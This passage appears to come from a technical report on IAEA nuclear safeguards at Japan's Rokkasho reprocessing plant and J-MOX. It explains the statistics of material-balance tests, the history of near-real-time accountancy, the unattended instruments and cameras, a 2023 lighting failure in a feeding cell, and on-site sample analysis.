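If the same 8 kg instead disappears evenly over the year, each of the 36 balances is short by 0.22 kg, a tenth of a standard deviation. The chance that at least one of them raises an alarm is about 7 percent, compared with 5 percent in a year without theft.

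Adding up all 36 balances works better against the slow theft. Random errors partly cancel, so the total has a standard deviation of 2.2 × √36, or 13.3 kg. A loss of 8 kg over the year then sets off the alarm 15 percent of the time. That chance is no higher if the thief takes all 8 kg at once.

| Test (false alarms in 5 percent of years) | 8 kg taken in one period | 8 kg spread evenly over the year |
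|---|---|---|
| Each ten-day balance separately | 73 percent | 7 percent |
| One total for the year | 15 percent | 15 percent |

These figures are optimistic. A systematic error of 0.3 percent would shift every balance by about 0.7 kg in the same direction, three times what the slow thief takes. It would hardly affect the search for a sudden loss, but over the year it would add up to 24 kg and cut the 15 percent to about 9 percent.

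Inventory errors do more harm to the ten-day test. If each inventory had a random error of 2 kg, the standard deviation of a balance would rise from 2.2 to 3.6 kg, because every balance includes two inventories. The chance of detecting a sudden 8 kg loss would fall from 73 to about 22 percent. The scale models and the careful choice of a cut-off time are meant to prevent this.

Burr and colleagues put the usual alarm threshold at two to three standard deviations. With 36 balances a year, about 5 percent of years without a loss would have a false alarm at three standard deviations, compared with 56 percent at two.

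### Tests on the whole series

Testing each balance separately wastes information. Five results in a row at 1.5 standard deviations would be very suspicious, even though none would reach the alarm line. Statisticians have several ways of combining results, most of which come from factory quality control.

The simplest is the cumulative sum, the running total of all MUF values so far:

C(n) = MUF(1) + MUF(2) + … + MUF(n)

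Each closing inventory is also the next opening inventory, with the opposite sign, so the inventories between the first and the last cancel. C(n) is therefore the material balance for the whole period from the start to balance n. It is good at revealing a slow loss. However, if the plant has measured slightly too much plutonium for six months, the total will be well below zero, and a theft that begins in the seventh month may only bring it back to around zero.

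Page's test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero:

S(n) = the larger of 0 and S(n−1) + X(n) − k

Here X(n) is the latest result in standard deviations, and S starts at zero. The constant k is an allowance that the test subtracts each time, so that ordinary fluctuations do not build up. There is an alarm when S reaches a chosen limit h. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, a series might run like this:

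| Balance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result X | 0.2 | −0.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Page's total S | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 4.3 |

The alarm comes at the seventh balance, although no single result is above two standard deviations, because the test uses past results as well as the latest one. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a review of such methods, describes this as the main advantage over a chart that judges each result separately. According to *Sequential analysis in a continuous spin-noise quantum sensor* (2025), Lorden proved that, for independent observations and a given rate of false alarms, no other test has a shorter worst-case average delay in detecting a change.

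The right value of k is about half the expected loss per balance, so it is larger for sudden thefts than for slow ones. Since inspectors do not know which to expect, they can run two versions of the test side by side, one with a large k and one with a small k. This combination is called a joint Page's test. It helps little in detecting the theft of 8 kg spread over 36 balances, because the theft adds only a tenth of a standard deviation to each balance.

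Lorden's proof assumes independent results, and successive MUF values are not independent. If the operator reads a closing inventory 1 kg too low, that balance shows 1 kg too much missing and the next one 1 kg too little. Inspectors can remove this link by converting the MUF values into residuals, R. The first residual is simply the first MUF. After that,

R(n) = MUF(n) + a × R(n−1)

where a is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the inventory the two balances share, divided by the variance of the previous residual. With an error of 2.2 kg in the transfers and 2 kg in each inventory, a is 4 / 12.9, or 0.31, for the second balance. If the first MUF was 3 kg, the second residual is the second MUF plus 0.9 kg. The correction offsets, on average, the error that the shared inventory has carried over.

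Dividing each residual by its standard deviation puts the series on one scale. The resulting series is called SITMUF (standardised, independently transformed MUF), and Burr and Hamada (2014) apply a joint Page-type test to it.

The short formula above covers only the shared inventory. A systematic error in measuring a tank also links the errors in all the balances that include that tank. The general method therefore subtracts from each MUF the value predicted from all the earlier ones. To do this, inspectors need a table of how the errors in every pair of balances are related, which they have to estimate from the operator's measurement errors. If the estimates are wrong, the residuals and the false-alarm rate will be wrong too.

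### The patient diverter

The gap between 7 and 15 percent in the 36-balance example illustrates a general result that Rudolf Avenhaus and John Jaech published in 1981. Avenhaus (1982) proves it in *Analysis of Decision Procedures for a Sequence of Inventory Periods*, which treats safeguards as a game. The state chooses how to spread a theft of total size M over the year to minimize the chance of detection, and the inspectors choose a test with a fixed false-alarm rate to maximize it.

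If the inspectors knew how the state had spread the theft, they could give more weight to the balances where the loss stood out most clearly from the errors. The state would respond by taking more in periods with large errors and less in periods with small ones. Its best plan is to take, in each period, a share of M equal to that period's contribution to the variance of the yearly total. (The contribution includes any links with the errors in other periods.)

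The inspectors' best test against that plan gives every balance the same weight. It adds up the MUF values, so it is equivalent to the yearly balance and has the same chance of detecting a loss. A different plan would not help the state either, because the yearly total depends only on how much it took, not on when. In the example, all 36 balances have the same error, so the state's best plan is to take 0.22 kg each time, and no test has more than a 15 percent chance of detecting that.

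Splitting the year into more balances therefore does not improve the chance of detecting theft by a state that spreads it in the way hardest to detect. It can even lower that chance if inspectors test each balance separately. Avenhaus cites a calculation in Avenhaus and Frick's *Game Theoretical Treatment of Material Accountability Problems* in which the chance of detection fell as the number of inventories rose.

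The proof assumes that the errors follow a bell curve and that both sides know how large and how correlated they are. It also assumes that the inspectors use only the MUF values, without cameras or tank gauges. Most importantly, it assumes that they reach their verdict at the end of the year and that an early detection counts for no more than a late one.

That last assumption is the easiest to challenge, since the IAEA has a one-month detection goal for separated plutonium. A yearly test that detects a January theft in December misses that goal, however likely it was to detect the theft. Avenhaus knew this and devoted half his report to tests that can raise an alarm during the year. He found them much harder to optimise, because someone must first decide how much a month's delay matters compared with a lower chance of detection. He quotes Shea and colleagues, who wrote in 1981 that in IAEA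 safeguards "the timeliness objective is never given equal importance in comparison to detection sensitivity".

He also had a political reason for keeping the year as the unit. States without nuclear weapons want a regular statement that nothing is missing. With Page's test there is no natural date for one, and its false-alarm rate takes the form of an average wait. (For separate tests on the ten-day balances in the example, the average wait would be about 700 balances, or nearly 20 years.)

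Burr and Hamada (2013) argue the opposite in *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting*. They compare yearly tests with frequent ones over periods of one and two years, and conclude that NRTA calls for a decision whenever new data arrive. Part of the case for this is that a theft need not fit within a calendar year. If a state spreads its theft evenly over two years, each yearly balance contains only half of it, whereas a running test can combine the evidence from both years.

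A second reply is that the worst-case plan is slow and risky for the state. It needs a year and 36 separate thefts to get one bomb's worth of plutonium, and a camera or an inspector could notice any of them. A state in a hurry cannot wait that long, and it is the one that the ten-day balances are most likely to catch.

Inspectors can also use both kinds of test. If they allot half of the 5 percent false-alarm probability to the ten-day balances and half to the yearly total, the chance that a ten-day balance reveals a sudden 8 kg loss drops from 73 to about 66 percent. That seems a modest reduction for keeping the yearly check. But the yearly check remains just as weak against a slow theft of 8 kg, so the main benefit of NRTA is faster detection.

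### From Tokai to Rokkasho

Research on NRTA at the Tokai reprocessing plant began in 1978 under TASTEX, the Tokai Advanced Safeguards Technology Experiment, which the United States convened to help the IAEA. In *An integrated Near-Real-Time Materials Accountancy Safeguards system*, Sawahata, Ikawa and colleagues (1981) report that the proposed scheme would meet the IAEA's quantity and timeliness goals, and that the team had moved on to trials in the plant. Tokai was a favourable test site because even a yearly balance there came close to the 8 kg goal.

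Other countries were working on the same idea. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Near-Real-Time Accounting* mentions a demonstration at the Barnwell plant, and by 1986 there had been trials at Karlsruhe and at Dounreay in Scotland. Software followed, and *An NRTA data processing system* describes PROMAC-J, which Japanese researchers wrote to process data from the field. Beedgen's *Present and Future Aspects of PROSA* presents PROSA, a Karlsruhe program that ran three tests on a series of balances at a false-alarm rate the user chose.

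Sources disagree about when routine use of NRTA began. Ehinger and Johnson date it to 1991 at the Tokai reprocessing plant, and an IAEA paper, *Meeting timeliness requirements in reprocessing plants*, says the agency had used NRTA in reprocessing since late 1990. But *Near Real Time Accountancy at JNC-1* (2014), by the IAEA specialist Richet, says routine use began at the Tokai MOX fuel plant in 1999 and reached the reprocessing plant in 2000.

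The earlier dates for the reprocessing plant are more convincing, because two sources support them independently. Richet probably means the introduction of a later system that let the IAEA evaluate the data both on site and at headquarters. If so, the reprocessing plant came first, in 1990 or 1991, and the MOX plant followed in 1999. Two smaller plutonium plants at Tokai followed in 2007 and 2014.

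The MOX plant had to wait a long time for near-real-time accountancy. Pillay, Picard and colleagues were already designing a system with the plant's operator in 1990 (*Systems Work for PFPF Near-Real-Time Accounting*), four years before the 69 kg discrepancy there became public. Frequent balances would have shown that discrepancy growing but would not have explained it, because powder that settles in a glove box looks the same in the accounts as powder that somebody removes a little at a time. Nakahara, of Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center, describes a computer model of a large MOX plant for studying how well the tests work when the MUF includes such deposits.

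At the reprocessing plant, NRTA let inspectors evaluate the monthly MUF more quickly, but Ehinger and Johnson report that the software was not "inspector friendly" and that the results regularly needed interpretation and follow-up. The operator had no reliable figures for its own measurement errors, which was a major problem because inspectors could not tell whether a result of three standard deviations was really three or only two. The plant was also old and only partly digital, so its accountants did not get data directly from the process.

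France developed a simpler approach at its UP2 plant, which reprocessed 1,800 tonnes of ordinary reactor fuel from 1976 on. *Safeguarding a reprocessing plant with the method of cumulated flux* explains that inspectors would verify everything that enters and leaves, and keep a running total of the difference, which is the amount that ought to be in the process. Every day they would compare this total with the amount the plant should contain by design. This avoids measuring columns and evaporators. However, the contents of a working plant vary from day to day, so a few missing kilograms could easily pass as normal variation.

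Rokkasho was to be the first plant to use NRTA under IAEA safeguards at full industrial scale. The scale models and the ten-day schedule are more thorough than anything at Tokai, but only full production can show how often the alarms would go off.

### Using more of the plant's data

Operators record much more than the accounts require, including temperatures, acid strengths and how long each step takes. Burr and colleagues propose using these records in the same way as MUF values. A model of the process predicts what an instrument should read, and the differences between the actual and predicted readings form another series to test.

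One of their examples is the tank where acid dissolves the chopped fuel. A state could use weak acid or stop the process early to leave extra plutonium in the metal casings, and later recover it from the waste. A model can use the acid strength, temperature and time to predict how much plutonium should remain in the casings. A neutron counter already measures the actual amount, but when they wrote, nobody was comparing the two figures. Since the casings should contain very little plutonium, even a modest excess would stand out.

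Burr and colleagues studied the combined method by simulating a different type of plant, with 13 vessels, and testing 13 daily series alongside the overall material balance. They caution that the method gives a high chance of detection only for sudden losses and for the diversion routes its designers specified. They wrote that nobody in 2015 was yet trying to use process data quantitatively to meet detection goals.

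Machine learning is a natural candidate for this work. *Bayesian Updating of Material Balances Covariance Matrices Using Training Data* cites a 1996 paper by Hamburg, Booth and Weinroth on detecting nuclear losses with a neural network. Real plants can supply years of training data on normal operation, but researchers have to simulate the thefts, and a program trained on simulated thefts may miss a method that nobody thought to simulate.

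The data also belong to the operator, and Burr and colleagues acknowledge that no method yet existed to authenticate them for international inspections. An operator who can alter the temperature and acid records can make a diversion look like normal operation.

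## Unattended instruments and cameras at Rokkasho and J-MOX

Because material balances at a large plant can miss a bomb's worth of plutonium, the IAEA also follows the plutonium as it moves. Most of its equipment at Rokkasho runs unattended, recording day and night and sending the data to a computer in the inspectors' office. Ehinger and Johnson attribute this to the plant's remoteness. At a site close to IAEA headquarters in Vienna, the agency might have relied more on inspectors.

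Some of the instruments measure plutonium from outside by detecting the neutrons or gamma rays it gives off (non-destructive assay). Cameras, seals and passage detectors, together called containment and surveillance, show whether material has moved since the last measurement. If that record has no gaps, inspectors have continuity of knowledge, so they can rely on that measurement instead of repeating it.

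### From the pond to the shears

Spent fuel arrives in shipping casks, which JNFL unloads under water. Twelve cameras on the walls cover the storage ponds, and six underwater cameras in the unloading bays show that the casks leave empty. Every assembly then passes through a canal with neutron and gamma detectors, 16 of them in all. Spent fuel gives off both kinds of radiation, whereas the used metal parts that come with it give off only gamma rays. The positions of the detectors also reveal whether fuel is coming in or going out. (The underwater cameras guard against an obvious trick, which is to put shielding in front of the detectors.)

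These readings show that an object is spent fuel and not a dummy, but they don't show how much plutonium it contains. Inspectors can measure that only after the fuel has dissolved.

An assembly moves upright from the pond into a feeding cell, where a crane lays it on its side and pushes it towards the shears. Four units in the cell walls record its passage. Each combines a camera, a neutron detector and an ionisation chamber, which measures gamma radiation. A radiation-resistant camera covers the shears on each line. But inspectors depend on JNFL's own cameras to read an assembly's serial number, and nothing protects those pictures against tampering.

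The chopped metal casings, called hulls, leave the dissolver in drums. Inspectors use three neutron counters on each of the two lines to check that nobody has left extra plutonium in them. Plutonium itself gives off too few neutrons to stand out, so the counters measure curium-244, which forms alongside it in the reactor and gives off far more. Inspectors then assume that

plutonium in hulls = curium in hulls × (plutonium ÷ curium in the dissolved fuel)

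The on-site laboratory calculates the ratio from a sample of the dissolved fuel. The method assumes that undissolved fuel has the same ratio, which is doubtful and was still being debated by specialists in 2009. Ehinger and Johnson call the result "semi-quantitative", but it is independent of JNFL, which measures the same hulls by a different method.

### Pressure gauges on the tanks

Once the fuel is liquid, cameras are of little use and pressure gauges take over. A thin tube runs down into the tank and air bubbles slowly out of the end. The pressure it takes to push the air out depends on the weight of the liquid above. Two tubes that end at different depths give both the density and the height of the liquid:

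density = pressure difference ÷ (g × vertical distance between the tube ends)

height above the lower end = pressure at the lower end ÷ (g × density)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. If the tube ends are half a metre apart in height and their pressures differ by 6,870 pascals, the density is 1,400 kg per cubic metre. If the pressure in the lower tube is 27,470 pascals above the air pressure in the tank, the liquid stands 2 metres above the end of that tube. A calibration for each tank converts the height into a volume.

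The 12 most important vessels have high-accuracy gauges independent of JNFL's. In commissioning tests, they measured volume to within 0.05 percent. For a tank holding 40 kg of plutonium, that would be 20 grams of plutonium, not counting the error in measuring concentration. The tanks used to measure the plant's input and output also have instruments that check the air flow, because a fault in the air supply would make the gauge readings wrong.

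For 80 other vessels, the IAEA takes a copy of the signal from JNFL's sensors. Most of these are ordinary industrial pressure gauges, and the rest measure temperature or, on the extraction columns, neutrons. They are less accurate than the IAEA's gauges, and if a sensor sends a false reading, the IAEA's copy will be false too.

### Comparing each tank with the next

Inspectors used tank levels as evidence long before Rokkasho. At Karlsruhe they copied the movements of 25 tanks by hand from paper charts, and several times used them to settle a discrepancy. The operator owned the charts, but would have had to falsify several of them consistently to hide a transfer. At Tokai, computers collected the data, but inspectors still had to judge the graphs by eye.

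Software at Rokkasho divides each tank's record into events, such as filling, waiting and emptying, and compares each event with a reference pattern. For example, a tank might normally fill in an hour, stay at a constant level while JNFL stirs and samples the contents, and then empty in 40 minutes. If the level drops slightly when it should be constant, the software raises an alarm.

The software also compares the volume that leaves one vessel with the volume that arrives in the next. If one tank falls by 1,000 litres and the next rises by only 980, 20 litres are missing, which would contain 2 kg of plutonium at 100 grams per litre. If each volume has an error of 0.05 percent, measurement error could account for only about one litre of the gap.

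A material balance would give only one figure for the whole area, up to ten days later, and a 2 kg shortfall could easily be measurement error. The tank data show where and when the liquid disappeared, so inspectors know which vessels to measure.

Tank data can also reveal the secret reprocessing of undeclared fuel. A state could take away the plutonium from this fuel and its accounts would still balance, because the material had never been in them. But the tanks would fill and empty more often than the declared fuel could explain. Ehinger and Johnson describe a set of such measures at Rokkasho, meant to show that the plant is running as its operator declared.

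At THORP, some of the liquid sent from one vessel leaked before it reached the next. Comparing the amount sent with the amount received would probably have exposed the loss much sooner than the eight months it took the company's accountants.

Like THORP's daily balances, the method can miss a theft if the thief tops up the tank with liquid of the same density. It could also miss a leak or theft small enough to fall within the gauges' measurement error. The reference patterns depend on the plant doing the same things in the same way each time, so a plant that often stops and restarts would produce many false alarms.

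### Powder in glove boxes

In the section that turns plutonium solution into MOX powder, 142 neutron detectors on the glove boxes estimate how much plutonium each box holds. Each detector also picks up neutrons from neighbouring boxes, so a computer has to interpret the readings together. A simplified case has two boxes and two detectors, each counting 100 neutrons a second for every kilogram in its own box and 20 for every kilogram next door. If the detectors read 340 and 260, then

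100a + 20b = 340
20a + 100b = 260

and the boxes hold 3 kg and 2 kg.

The system runs continuously, so it can show powder moving along the line as well as deposits that remain after cleaning. During the test runs, engineers put known amounts of plutonium into the boxes to adjust the calibration. The calculation also needs the mix of plutonium isotopes, because some emit far more neutrons than others. The mix comes from data on the solution that entered the section. If the plutonium emitted 10 percent fewer neutrons per kilogram than the calculation assumed, the estimate would be 10 percent too low.

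A separate set of neutron detectors, 18 on each of the two lines, covers the places where containers of powder wait for the next step. These detectors count the containers and estimate how much plutonium they hold. For this estimate, the isotope figures come from JNFL, and inspectors check them afterwards against samples of the solution.

### The canister station and the doubly watched store

JNFL packs the finished powder into cans and puts three cans in a canister. Each canister goes through an unattended measuring station twice, once empty and once full, and a camera reads its number both times. A scale accurate to within 0.042 percent gives the weight of the contents, so the error on a 50 kg load would be at most 21 grams.

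Weight alone would not reveal that someone had replaced plutonium oxide with uranium oxide, so the station also counts neutrons. A plutonium nucleus that splits by itself releases several neutrons at almost the same moment, and the station picks out those that arrive together. Moisture in the powder slows the neutrons and distorts the count. Two rings of detectors that respond differently to slow neutrons allow this to be corrected.

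The neutron count comes mostly from the isotope plutonium-240. An operator could therefore remove some plutonium and hide the loss by declaring a smaller share of plutonium-240 than the remaining plutonium contained. To prevent this, three gamma detectors, one facing each can, check JNFL's isotope figures. The canister station is therefore one of the places where inspectors depend least on the operator.

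After the measurement, the canister travels by cart to the store. Neutron detectors and eight cameras along the two possible routes show that it went straight there.

The store has two separate layers of surveillance. One is a pair of cameras overlooking the storage pits. The other consists of neutron detectors at the entrance hatch, the unloading position and the personnel door, a metal seal on the back door, and a camera at the unloading position that records each canister's number. If one layer fails, the other can preserve continuity of knowledge, and inspectors may not have to remeasure the contents at the monthly and yearly checks.

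If each layer failed on one day in 100, and the failures were unrelated, both would fail on the same day once in 10,000 days. A long power cut could disable both at once, though the seal would still be in place. The arrangement works best when the two layers share as few causes of failure as possible.

### Waste and uranium

Waste also needs checking, since a state could label plutonium as waste to get it out of the plant. Glass canisters matter most because the IAEA ends safeguards on plutonium in glass, which it considers hardly practical to recover.

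| Material | Equipment | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Canisters of waste in glass | Neutron counters; cameras and gamma detectors on the route | The canister is full, contains no watery liquid and goes through only once; a rough plutonium figure from the curium |
| Crates of low-level waste | Neutron counters and two cameras | A rough plutonium figure, using ratios that JNFL supplies for each building |
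| Crates with traces of separated plutonium | A neutron counter that an inspector attends | Whether JNFL's figures hold for crates picked at random |
| Waste drums from the powder section | A gamma detector on a trolley | The plutonium content, down to less than a gram in about 15 minutes, without using JNFL's isotope figures |
| Bottles of uranium oxide | A portable gamma detector and a scale | Enrichment and weight of bottles picked at random |

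Uranium bottles then go into storage bays, where the IAEA again uses two layers of safeguards. Four cameras record the bottles on the way in, and a seal locks the rail of the transfer machine once a bay is full.

### Too many cameras

Rokkasho has more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras, which produce hundreds of signals. Ehinger and Johnson think there are too many cameras. Seventy cameras record 1,680 hours of footage every day, and inspectors still spend a great deal of time reviewing it, even with software that shortens the work. In many difficult places, the designers installed a camera where a more inventive automatic sensor might have done the job.

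They also want future instruments to be more sensitive and reliable. Each instrument should report on its own condition, so that technicians in Vienna can diagnose a fault and tell an inspector how to repair it. It should have exchangeable modules, with spares on site. The software that combines all the data should review them automatically and flag anything that does not match the operator's declaration. At Rokkasho the IAEA started on this software much too late, and JNFL had to make costly changes to the format of its declarations.

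For all the equipment, they judged that the most valuable resource was well-trained inspectors who know the plant.

### Two hours of darkness in 2023

On 28 January 2023, one of Rokkasho's two feeding cells was completely dark for about two hours because three light bulbs had burnt out, and the cameras there recorded nothing useful. The events that led to this began in 2014.

In August of that year a lightning strike put out all the lights in the feeding cells, and inspectors had to verify the spent fuel again. A month later the lights went out during electrical work, and JNFL had not warned the IAEA. The agency then asked for lighting that would stay on during a power cut. A test showed that one lamp on the east wall gave the cameras enough light. JNFL agreed to connect three of the cell's 11 lamps to a supply with a backup diesel generator, and finished the work in January 2018.

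One of the three bulbs burnt out in October 2017, before the change was complete. The second burnt out in October 2018 and the third in October 2021. The manufacturer had stopped making them, and Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL) could not get enough spares. According to JNFL's first report on the incident, the maintenance department knew about the bulbs but did not tell the other departments, because there was still enough light for its own work. Four of the five departments involved knew that the cell must never go completely dark.

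On the day, electricians switched off the ordinary supply to inspect a distribution board. JNFL had told the IAEA that some of the lights would go out, and JNFL assumed that the three backup lamps were on. Nobody looked into the cell, partly because JNFL had closed the surrounding corridors, which were dark too.

Two inspectors from the Nuclear Material Control Center could still have discovered the failure two days later, when they reviewed the weekend's footage for the Japanese state. The center recounts what happened in *日本原燃株式会社 再処理工場 前処理建屋 燃料供給セル A 系におけるセル内照明の全消灯の発見及び原子力規制委員会への報告に関する遅れについて* (2023). One inspector noticed that most of the pictures were dark. The other checked JNFL's notice that the two feeding cells would stay partly lit, and found two lit pictures on the screen. Each cell has two cameras, so there should have been four lit pictures, and the two on the screen came from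 the same cell. The screen identified cameras only by serial number, the instructions did not explain how to compare pictures with notices, and the inspector was busy. The inspector concluded that the lighting matched the notice and reported no problem, although the written record of the review showed that one cell had been completely dark.

The IAEA noticed the darkness in its own review and wrote to JNFL on 9 February, 12 days after the event. JNFL found the burnt-out bulbs that morning and had replaced them by 23 February. It stated that no fuel had been in the cell and that the crane's records showed no movement (Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited's summary). That is probably true, since the plant was not operating. But the statement and the records both come from the operator, whose claims the cameras are there to check. The radiation detectors on the feeding line work without light, yet the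 IAEA still warned that it might have to verify the fuel in the ponds again. Fuel can leave the ponds through the feeding cell, so two hours of darkness there could cast doubt on an inventory of nearly 3,000 tonnes.

Japan's nuclear regulator ordered an investigation. In April 2023 it sent back the report from Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL) because the report did not make clear which department had been responsible for the lamps or whether the company had enough staff for safeguards work. The regulator accepted a revised version in March 2024. By then, according to JNFL's second report, the company had set rules for maintaining equipment that safeguards depend on and added three people to the responsible department. It also planned to fit longer-lasting LED lamps by fiscal 2027. The inspection center added the cells' names to its reference pictures and now has both inspectors compare the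 footage with JNFL's notices.

None of this involved sophisticated equipment. The bulbs in an agreed backup failed one at a time over four years, and the inspector who compared the pictures with the notice saw what the notice described. The IAEA's independent review still caught the problem well within the timeliness goal for spent fuel.

### A fuel plant designed for remote inspection

The IAEA wants software to do much more of the reviewing at J-MOX, the fuel plant next door. It set up a project for the plant in 2005 (Chew, Emmer and colleagues, 2024, *J-MOX Project*). Machines will carry out the whole process, so the instruments have to measure plutonium as powder, pellets, rods and finished assemblies without interrupting them.

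The J-MOX design has more than 20 unattended assay systems and more than 50 cameras. All will send data to a central server, where software will compare the measured stocks and flows with JNFL's declarations. Chew and colleagues expect this to let inspectors monitor the line remotely and disrupt production less. The number of cameras is still large given the lesson from Rokkasho.

The safeguards plan for J-MOX has been fairly stable for a decade. *Current Status of J-MOX Safeguards Design and Future Prospects* (Sampei, Shimizu and colleagues, 2014) already described frequent declarations by the operator, measurement of all material moving between parts of the plant, cameras and seals on the stores, and inspections at random times. The IAEA first drafted its approach in 2006 and was revising it in 2024 to fit its current objectives for Japan as a whole.

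Much of the equipment comes from PFPF, the Tokai fuel plant where 69 kg of plutonium went unaccounted for. *Advanced Safeguards Approaches for New TRU Fuel Fabrication Facilities* (Durst, Ehinger and colleagues, 2007) describes unattended instruments there that measure canisters, glove boxes, fuel rods and assemblies. PFPF also had an image-processing system that detected changes in the areas under surveillance, so inspectors did not have to find them by eye. Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States is developing a system for J-MOX that will measure deposits in the glove boxes, like those that caused the discrepancy at PFPF. JNFL will own the system, and the IAEA still has to settle how to take a trustworthy copy of its signals.

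The accuracy the instruments need depends on the kind of cheating. Inspectors distinguish between gross defects, where all or most of an item's declared material is missing; partial defects, where a substantial part is missing; and bias defects, where someone has taken a little from each of many items. Durst and colleagues put the accuracy for detecting partial defects at about 5 percent, which would be 2 kg for a fresh assembly holding 40 kg of plutonium. A state that took 2 kg from each of four such assemblies would have enough for a bomb. Detecting a bias defect requires much more accurate measurement.

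Two new instruments address these needs. The Advanced Fuel Assembly System measures finished assemblies, using neutron detectors to find the length of the part that contains fuel. Inspectors can multiply this length by the plutonium per centimetre to get the total plutonium. Measuring the length previously required an inspector. The Advanced Verification for Inventory sample System measures loose material such as powder and pellets. It has to detect bias defects and process many samples quickly.

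The Japan Atomic Energy Agency tested both instruments on real MOX in its own fuel plants. Nagatani, Kawasue and colleagues (2014) report in *JAEA's Contribution to Development of J-MOX Safeguards System* that both met the IAEA's requirements, but their summary gives no measured errors that could be used in a material balance. Ten years later, Chew and colleagues wrote that the assembly system was still being tested at PFPF and an improved canister station at Los Alamos. Each of these tests covered a single instrument, and the complete system, with its server and software, can only be tested in the finished plant.

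That will take a while, since JNFL does not plan to make the first fuel there until fiscal 2030. It cannot install equipment in J-MOX, including the IAEA's, until the regulator has completed its safety reviews. The IAEA based its original budget on a start in 2012, but prices have risen since then, and any further delay would mean paying project staff for longer. Instruments that arrive early need proper storage, and some hardware and software may be out of date before anyone switches them on. Cameras are the exception, since the IAEA can use them at other plants and buy new ones later.

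## The on-site laboratory

The tank gauges cannot measure plutonium concentration, so inspectors also need to have samples analyzed in a laboratory. Their most accurate method is destructive analysis, a chemical measurement that uses up the sample. Inspectors at most plants send samples to the IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. At Rokkasho, they can send most samples through a tube to an on-site laboratory that the IAEA runs jointly with Japan.

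### Why the laboratory is at the plant

The LASCAR forum recommended an on-site laboratory to save shipping costs and get results in time. Samples sent to Seibersdorf must be small and dry, and JNFL would have to prepare them and do a lot of paperwork. If shipping and analysis took four weeks, inspectors on Rokkasho's ten-day schedule would close two more balances before getting the results for the first.

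Ehinger and Johnson list several other advantages. Analysts on site can work with larger portions and return the leftovers to the process instead of creating waste. Inspectors keep better control of the samples, which reduces the chance of tampering. JNFL's staff also handle fewer samples, which makes accidents less likely.

The laboratory saves a lot of shipping. According to an IAEA fact sheet (2012), the laboratory was analysing around 80 samples a year and would be able to handle 350 once the plant was fully operational. The laboratories in Austria received about 600 samples of nuclear material a year at the time.

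Still, 350 samples is not many for a plant of this size. Spread over 36 inventory checks a year, they would allow fewer than ten per check, even if inspectors took none at any other time. If the plant filled its input tank 200 times a year, as in the earlier example, sampling every filling would use more than half of them. Inspectors therefore have to choose what to sample and rely on tank gauges for much of the rest.

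### The journey of one sample

The inspectors share JNFL's automatic sampling system, so they must make sure that their samples come from the right tank and that nobody swaps them on the way. The IAEA writes the sampling plan, because if JNFL chose the tanks, it could steer inspectors away from one whose contents it had misdeclared.

The sample travels in a jug, which is a plastic vial inside a protective cartridge. The vial has a vacuum behind a seal that a needle can pierce. A feeding machine reserved for inspectors holds the empty jugs, and JNFL sends them out on the inspectors' schedule. Using a separate machine makes it harder for JNFL to slip in a vial that already contains some acid, which would dilute the sample. The vacuum also guards against this, because a vial that had already been pierced would no longer draw in liquid properly.

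An air-driven tube carries the jug at 20 metres a second to one of 23 sampling benches, spread over six buildings. Each bench can serve up to 24 tanks, with a separate needle for each. The needle pierces the seal, and the vacuum draws in the sample.

The operator could cheat at the bench by supplying liquid from another tank. The inspectors' authentication system is supposed to confirm that the sample comes from the correct tank and that the sampling points are still connected to the declared benches. But detectors on the tubes register only the jug, so inspectors also have to check the pipes behind the bench during construction. They can also compare the sample's density with the density from the tank's pressure gauges. If the gauges give 1,400 kg per cubic metre and the sample is 1,350, the sample may well have come from somewhere else.

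The full jug then returns through the tubes. Switches can send it in up to six directions, and some routes lead to JNFL's own laboratory. An operator could try to divert the jug, swap the vial and send it on. To prevent this, the inspectors have their own light-beam detectors at strategic points, separate from the ones JNFL uses to find jammed jugs. These detectors track the empty jug to the bench and the full one to the on-site laboratory, and record how long each trip takes. A jug should cover 300 metres in about 15 seconds, so a one-minute stop to swap vials would be obvious.

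The IAEA also considered unattended sampling for the older plant at Tokai but concluded that installing an acceptable system there would be too intrusive and expensive.

Even a sample that nobody has tampered with can give a wrong result. If the liquid in the tank is poorly mixed, a sample may not represent the whole tank. JNFL and the inspectors also use the same sampling system, so comparing their results will not reveal errors that the system introduces. For example, if evaporation makes every sample 0.2 percent too concentrated, both laboratories' figures will be too high by that amount.

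### Measuring the plutonium

Samples of dissolved fuel are so radioactive that staff handle them with mechanical arms in a shielded hot cell. According to *Safeguards Inspector (Radioanalyst)(P3)*, an IAEA job advertisement for the laboratory, facility operators do some of this work while an IAEA analyst watches.

The fastest of the main methods is hybrid K-edge densitometry, which needs no chemical treatment of the solution. Uranium absorbs X-rays much more strongly above a certain energy, called its K-edge. The instrument sends X-rays through the sample and compares how many get through just below and just above that energy. The concentration is then

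uranium concentration = C × ln(X-rays below the edge ÷ X-rays above it)

where C is a constant that analysts find by measuring a solution of known concentration. If a solution with 100 grams of uranium per litre gives a ratio of 2, C is 144, and a ratio of 4 means 200 grams per litre.

Dissolved fuel contains much less plutonium than uranium, so the instrument measures the plutonium indirectly. The two elements give off X-rays at different energies, and comparing the strengths of the two signals gives the ratio of plutonium to uranium. If the solution has 200 grams of uranium per litre and one gram of plutonium for every 100 grams of uranium, it has 2 grams of plutonium per litre.

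Isotope dilution mass spectrometry is slower but more accurate. Analysts weigh a portion of the sample and add a known amount of a reference material, called a spike, that has a different mix of isotopes. The mass spectrometer heats the mixture until it gives off charged atoms, and a magnet bends the paths of the lighter atoms more than those of the heavier ones. Analysts can then measure the ratio between the isotopes.

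In a simplified case, the sample contains only plutonium-239 and the spike is 1 milligram of plutonium-242. If the instrument finds two atoms of plutonium-239 for every atom of plutonium-242, then

plutonium in the portion = 1 mg × 2 × (239 ÷ 242) = 1.98 mg

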